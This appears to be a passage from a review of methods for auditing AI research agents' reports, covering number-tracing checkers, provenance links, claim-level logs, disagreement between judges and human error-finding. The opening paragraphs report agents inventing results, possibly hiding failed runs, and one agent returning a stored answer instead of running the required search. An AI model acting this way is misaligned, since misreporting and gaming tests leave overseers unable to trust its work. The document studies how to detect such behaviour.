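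An explicit plan to hide a failed run, written in an agent's reasoning, is strong evidence of deception, but the absence of one proves little because a model's stated reasoning need not reflect how it reached its output. Investigators also have to establish which part of a system had the information. In MLR-Bench, one model could run the experiments and another write the paper, so the second could repeat invented results without having invented them. If the code labels the data as simulated, investigators need to check whether the model that wrote the paper received that label.

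What an agent discloses in its files is also evidence of whether it meant to deceive. On a task about correcting errors in quantum computers, one agent in Fei and colleagues' tests submitted a program that by default returned a stored answer instead of running the required search. The judge classed this as gaming the test. But a comment at the top of the code explained what the program did, and the stored answer had probably come from a real search in an earlier session. The results alone would mislead a reader, but the disclosure in the code makes an intention to deceive less likely. Investigators could also rerun the task with the same obstacle and tell the agent that an incomplete report is acceptable. If the agent then stops inventing results, the invention was probably a response to the demand for a finished result.

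## Checking an agent's report against its files

An agent's report can contain hundreds of numbers and its files many thousands, so a supervisor needs a program to do at least some of the checking. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested the obvious method, searching the files for each number in the report, on results they had labelled by hand. The search accepted every traceable number, but in their two samples it also accepted 87 and 95 percent of the numbers that lacked proper support.

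Most of those numbers were in the files but were attributed to the wrong result, so checking whether a number appears in the files can't catch these errors. A useful check has to establish which result a number belongs to.

### From a number to its source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that checks an agent's report against its files without a language model, so it always gives the same verdict on the same files. It works in five steps.

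1. Extract the claims. The program takes every number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from the paper. It skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years. It also saves the context, which is the surrounding 160 characters for a number in prose and the row label, column heading and caption for a number in a table.
2. Index the results. The program lists every number in the result files and logs, together with its labels, such as a column heading. It leaves out the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because an agent can write a number there without having run anything.
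3. Match the values. A reported value matches any entry that rounds to it at the precision shown. For percentages, the program also multiplies the entries by 100, so that 8.04 percent matches 0.0804.
4. Score the context. If C is the set of content words around the number and E is the set of words in the entry's labels and file path, the score is |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|). The program keeps the best score among the matching entries, ignoring long lists of raw data.
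5. Compare with false values. The program shifts the number up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in its last decimal place and scores these ten false values in the same context. It then calculates p = (1 + false values that score at least as high) / 11.

The checker certifies a number if its score is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1. With ten false values for comparison, the lowest possible p is 1/11 (0.09) and the next is 2/11 (0.18), so the reported value has to outscore all ten.

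If the context has nine content words and the entry has four, they must share at least two to reach a score of 0.12. One shared word gives 1 / (√12 × √9) = 0.10, and two give 2 / (√11 × √9) = 0.20.

One paper in the sample reported that an entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. Two entries matched. The better match, `half_chain_entropy_bits: 0.87487`, rounds to the reported value and scored 0.38. None of the false values (such as 0.8747 and 0.8751) scored as high, so the checker certified the number.

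Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for a method that used raw sensor data. This value matched 24 entries, so a simple search would have accepted it. But the best match was a training setting with a score of 0.11, and the checker did not certify the reported result. The annotators agreed with both verdicts, though the second was close.

### What "certified" and "not certified" mean

Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the two thresholds before they labelled any numbers. These are the results for all 211 labelled numbers, leaving out settings and extraction errors:

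| | Traceable | Not traceable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 78 | 7 | 85 |
| Not certified | 80 | 46 | 126 |
| Total | 158 | 53 | 211 |

Of the 85 certified numbers, 78 (92 percent) were traceable, so a certified number very probably comes from the result it describes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that the checker certifies only 23 percent of all the numbers in such papers, a smaller share than in this sample.

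A number without a certificate can still be right, since 80 of the 126 were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. For 18, an unrelated entry such as a log line scored higher than the right one. Another 13 fell just short of the required score, typically because the sentence reported several numbers and so contained many words that didn't match. For the other six, a false value scored just as well, as happens in a dense grid of similar results.

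The comparison with false values did not make the checker more accurate on the labelled numbers. Without it, the checker would have certified 103 numbers, of which 95 (again 92 percent) were traceable. The comparison does help catch invented numbers. When the researchers altered reported values to make them certainly wrong, the context score alone let 18.9 percent through, and the full checker 1.3 percent.

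### Adding a language model

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labelling guide, the context of each number and the three best-matching entries. The model accepted 95 percent of the traceable numbers, about twice as many as the checker did. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable numbers, while the checker accepted seven.

The two methods work better together. For the 129 numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, the published totals imply these counts:

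| Checker | Claude Opus 5.5 | Numbers | Traceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | Accepted | 52 | 51 |
| Not certified | Accepted | 50 | 40 |
| Certified | Rejected | 5 | 0 |
| Not certified | Rejected | 22 | 3 |

When the checker and Claude both accepted a number, it was almost always traceable. Only 3 of the 27 numbers that Claude rejected were traceable, so the numbers it rejects are good ones to look at first, even if the checker has certified them. Claude saw only entries that the checker's search had found, so the two methods are not fully independent.

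### Two judges, two pass rates

A judge that grades whole papers can examine things the checker can't, such as whether the code implements the method described. But its verdict depends on which model does the judging. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers from *Into the Unknown* with the official instructions and criteria. Claude passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed six. The two models disagreed on eight papers, and Claude passed seven of those.

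Each judge almost always agreed with itself when it regraded a paper, so repeated grading by the same judge would not have revealed the problem. Claude was most lenient towards agents running on models from its developer, Anthropic, but the difference between developers could be due to chance. The two judges also ran in different software, and nobody has determined which was right on the criteria where they disagreed. Both judges found the fewest failures in papers by OpenAI's agents and the most in papers by agents with open-weight models, so the ranking of these groups is more reliable than the number of passes.

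A judge can also overlook most of a paper's numbers. GPT-6 Astra rated the papers by Claude Opus 5.5 about as highly as those by GPT-5.6 Sol, but the checker certified 14 percent of Opus 5.5's numbers and 63 percent of Sol's. Only two or three of the judge's criteria for each paper covered whether numbers could be traced, so the judge may have checked a few prominent figures that happened to be right. Sol may also label its files in a way that suits the checker. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found no sign of this, but they could test it on only 34 of Sol's numbers.

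### Correctly traced and still wrong

A certificate shows only that a sentence matches a recorded result. If an agent's program adds the totals row to the regional rows and saves the doubled sum as total revenue, a report that quotes this sum will pass the check.

The data can also be wrong from the start. Rajpurohit and colleagues built a financial assistant that calculates every figure in Python and rejects any draft containing a number that isn't in the calculated notes. When they asked about NVIDIA's revenue, it answered with figures from a sample file about AMD, another chip company. Every number passed the check because the notes came from the same file.

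They then tested this weakness on 60 questions about company filings. A small model had to answer from a passage in which they had replaced the correct figure with a plausible wrong one. Checking the answers against this altered passage caught 35 percent of the wrong ones, compared with 77 percent when checking against the original. Asking the model each question five times did not help. The five answers agreed about as often as before, but the most common one was never right.

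The 77 percent is an upper limit, because the researchers knew that the original passage was correct. The other 23 percent must, under the scoring rule, have been wrong figures that also occur in the original passage. Even the better check only searched for a value, so it missed real numbers in the wrong place.

### Reports that contain their own links

Tracing a number is much easier if the agent records its source while writing. In Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, the model writes the name of a field instead of its value:

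```
Revenue in the South was {{ south.revenue_2025 }}.
```

The model writes a reference to a field in the data, and a program then inserts the field's value, such as 893. A reader can point at the number to see its source. The model can also write a calculation that uses several fields. Three of the researchers checked such references in basketball summaries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and more than 99 percent named the right field. When a program instead searched the data for each value after the text was finished, it found the right field only 35 to 46 percent of the time. The same small numbers recur in basketball statistics, so a search often finds the wrong player.

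Using a placeholder to insert the value prevents copying errors, but the model still chooses the field and writes the rest of the sentence. For example, "Revenue in the South rose to {{ south.revenue_2025 }}" would display the correct figure but be false if revenue had fallen.

*Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that lists the claims a report may make before the model starts writing. The list gives each claim's source, numbers and direction, and how strongly it may be worded. The program prints the numbers, and the model writes only the sentences that connect them. The paper compares this method with a template whose gaps the model fills with values it chooses.

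The researchers ran both systems repeatedly on the same brain-imaging results. Different runs shared 98.5 percent of their reported numbers when the reports were based on the list of claims, and 61.1 percent when they were based on the template. This measures consistency, not accuracy, since a report can be wrong in the same way every time. In a separate test on clinical trials, reviewers found that 17 of 119 template reports with a clear direction reversed it, reporting an increase as a decrease or vice versa. None of the 116 reports based on the list did so. The list already contained the right direction, so the test shows only that the system didn't change it when writing the report.

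The brain-imaging data also show why a claim may need more than one number. In one group of people, 10,041 brain connections differed between obese and normal-weight participants, but only eight differed after adjustment for body mass index. A report that gave only the first figure would be traceable to the data but misleading. Fan and colleagues' system links the two figures, but only because someone had run the adjusted analysis and written a rule for this case. Any error in the original analysis would also appear in the report.

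A link can also lead to the steps of a calculation. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a chatbot that reports that 31.3 percent of an online shop's users abandon their carts. The linked panel shows that the chatbot selected mobile users in South Africa, of whom 67.3 percent put something in a cart and 36 percent reached the checkout. The 31.3 percent is the difference between these two figures, so it is a share of all mobile users in South Africa. Among those who put something in a cart, the share who gave up was 31.3 / 67.3, or 46.5 percent. Someone who saw only the chatbot's sentence could easily confuse the two shares.

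### Logs written for an audit

An ordinary log records each call to a model or program, but not which result supports which sentence. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose that agents record every claim as a separate entry linked to its evidence, in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*. Suppose an agent writes in a draft that accuracy rose by 4.2 percentage points, but the experiment shows less. The log would contain the claim, the row of results it cites, both values and the verdict "unsupported". A supervisor could list all unsupported claims without reading hundreds of events. The log would also keep rejected results and human instructions, so an agent could not quietly drop a failed run.

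Yin and colleagues have not tested whether their proposal helps reviewers. The problem it addresses affects people as well as agents. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) describes an entry with two analysis files, one labelled with the code of a different specimen. Nothing in the notebook recorded which analysis the researchers had accepted.

### How well people find the errors

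Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they do so at least some of the time. The survey couldn't show how carefully they check or how many errors they find.

People who review data analyses often miss flaws, even when they expect them. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in eight analyses. Participants read a plain-language description of each analysis, with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the best reviewers earned a bonus. No flaw was obvious to everyone, and all ten people missed some that could have led to bad decisions. They were better at noticing faulty steps than at noticing that a step was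 missing.

In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed. When Virk and Liu put the steps in a numbered list for new participants, eight of nine noticed. When each step also included alternative methods, only four of nine did, perhaps because the extra technical detail was distracting. The list made little difference to how often people noticed most other flaws, and the groups were small.

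In *VArify* (2026), a study of AI answers about food science, participants tended to read the answer first and then look in the tables for evidence that matched it. Some stopped as soon as the answer fitted their expectations. Looking for a match is risky when a number is misattributed, because the matching value is easy to find.

Links save time. In an experiment by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 60 people checked basketball summaries for errors. In some summaries, a number had been replaced by a similar one from another field. With links, people decided about 20 percent faster but were no better at finding errors. In *HoT* (2025), which tested arithmetic and reading questions, people took nearly 25 percent less time when the supporting facts were highlighted.

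Law and colleagues seem to have found a much larger benefit. They showed 90 people six correct and four incorrect statements about website visits, with either program code, linked steps or nothing to explain them. Participants rated each statement from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

| Explanation | Average rating of correct statements | Average rating of incorrect statements |
|---|---|---|
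| None | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Linked steps | 2.79 | −2.17 |

Without an explanation, people rated the incorrect statements slightly higher than the correct ones. Seeing the code helped, although about half of the people who saw it were beginners at programming or had never programmed. The result for linked steps is harder to interpret. The interface had already marked every error in red, so the result shows that people believe a correct warning, but not that they would find the error without one. Law and colleagues also did not test what happens when the system marks a correct number or fails to mark a wrong one.

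Presenting an explanation as an interactive graph may help people find a faulty step. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people located the exact error in a model's reasoning 85.2 percent of the time with an interactive graph and 66.1 percent of the time with plain text. The study tested reasoning problems, so the gain may differ for data reports.

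### Where to spend limited review time

Suppose a report contains 100 results and the checker performs as it did for Alfaqeeh and colleagues. It would certify about 23 results, of which one or two would lack proper support. About 22 to 33 of the 77 uncertified results would also lack proper support. A reviewer will therefore find far more errors per hour by checking the uncertified results. The following order is based on this difference, though the rates come from a single benchmark and may differ for other reports.

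1. Choose the few numbers that the decision depends on, and look up or recalculate at least one of them before reading the agent's explanation. The participants in *VArify* often started from the answer and looked for confirmation.
2. Run the checker and a language-model verifier on all the numbers. Start with those that the verifier rejects, of which only 3 in 27 were traceable, then go on to those that only the verifier accepts, of which 40 in 50 were.
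3. For each number, open the source entry and compare the experiment, measure, statistic and unit with the sentence. Finding the value is not enough, because most unsupported numbers also occur somewhere in the files.
4. Compare the most important figures with the original data instead of the agent's notes. In the experiment by Rajpurohit and colleagues, this raised the share of errors caught from 35 to as much as 77 percent.
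5. Make a list of what the report should contain, such as every planned run, region and exclusion, and tick off each item. People often overlook missing steps, and an agent's own check can have the same gap, as Claude Fable 5's check of its planned runs did.
6. Read the words around the important numbers, especially "rose", "fell", "all" and the group that a percentage refers to. Links and certificates don't cover these words.
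7. Check a random sample of the certified numbers as well, and keep a record of the results.

A reviewer can use the record to decide when it is safe to stop checking a certain kind of number. If the true error rate is q, the chance of finding no errors in n independent checks is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/q, so ruling out an error rate of 2 percent takes about 150 checks without an error. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends this rule and applies it to 140 error-free briefs written by an AI model, which gives an upper limit of about 2.1 percent on the error rate. But the briefs came from only 20 sets of documents. If briefs from the same set tend to share errors, the 140 briefs amount to fewer than 140 independent checks. With only 20 independent checks, the limit would be about 14 percent. A reviewer should therefore draw the sample from many different reports.
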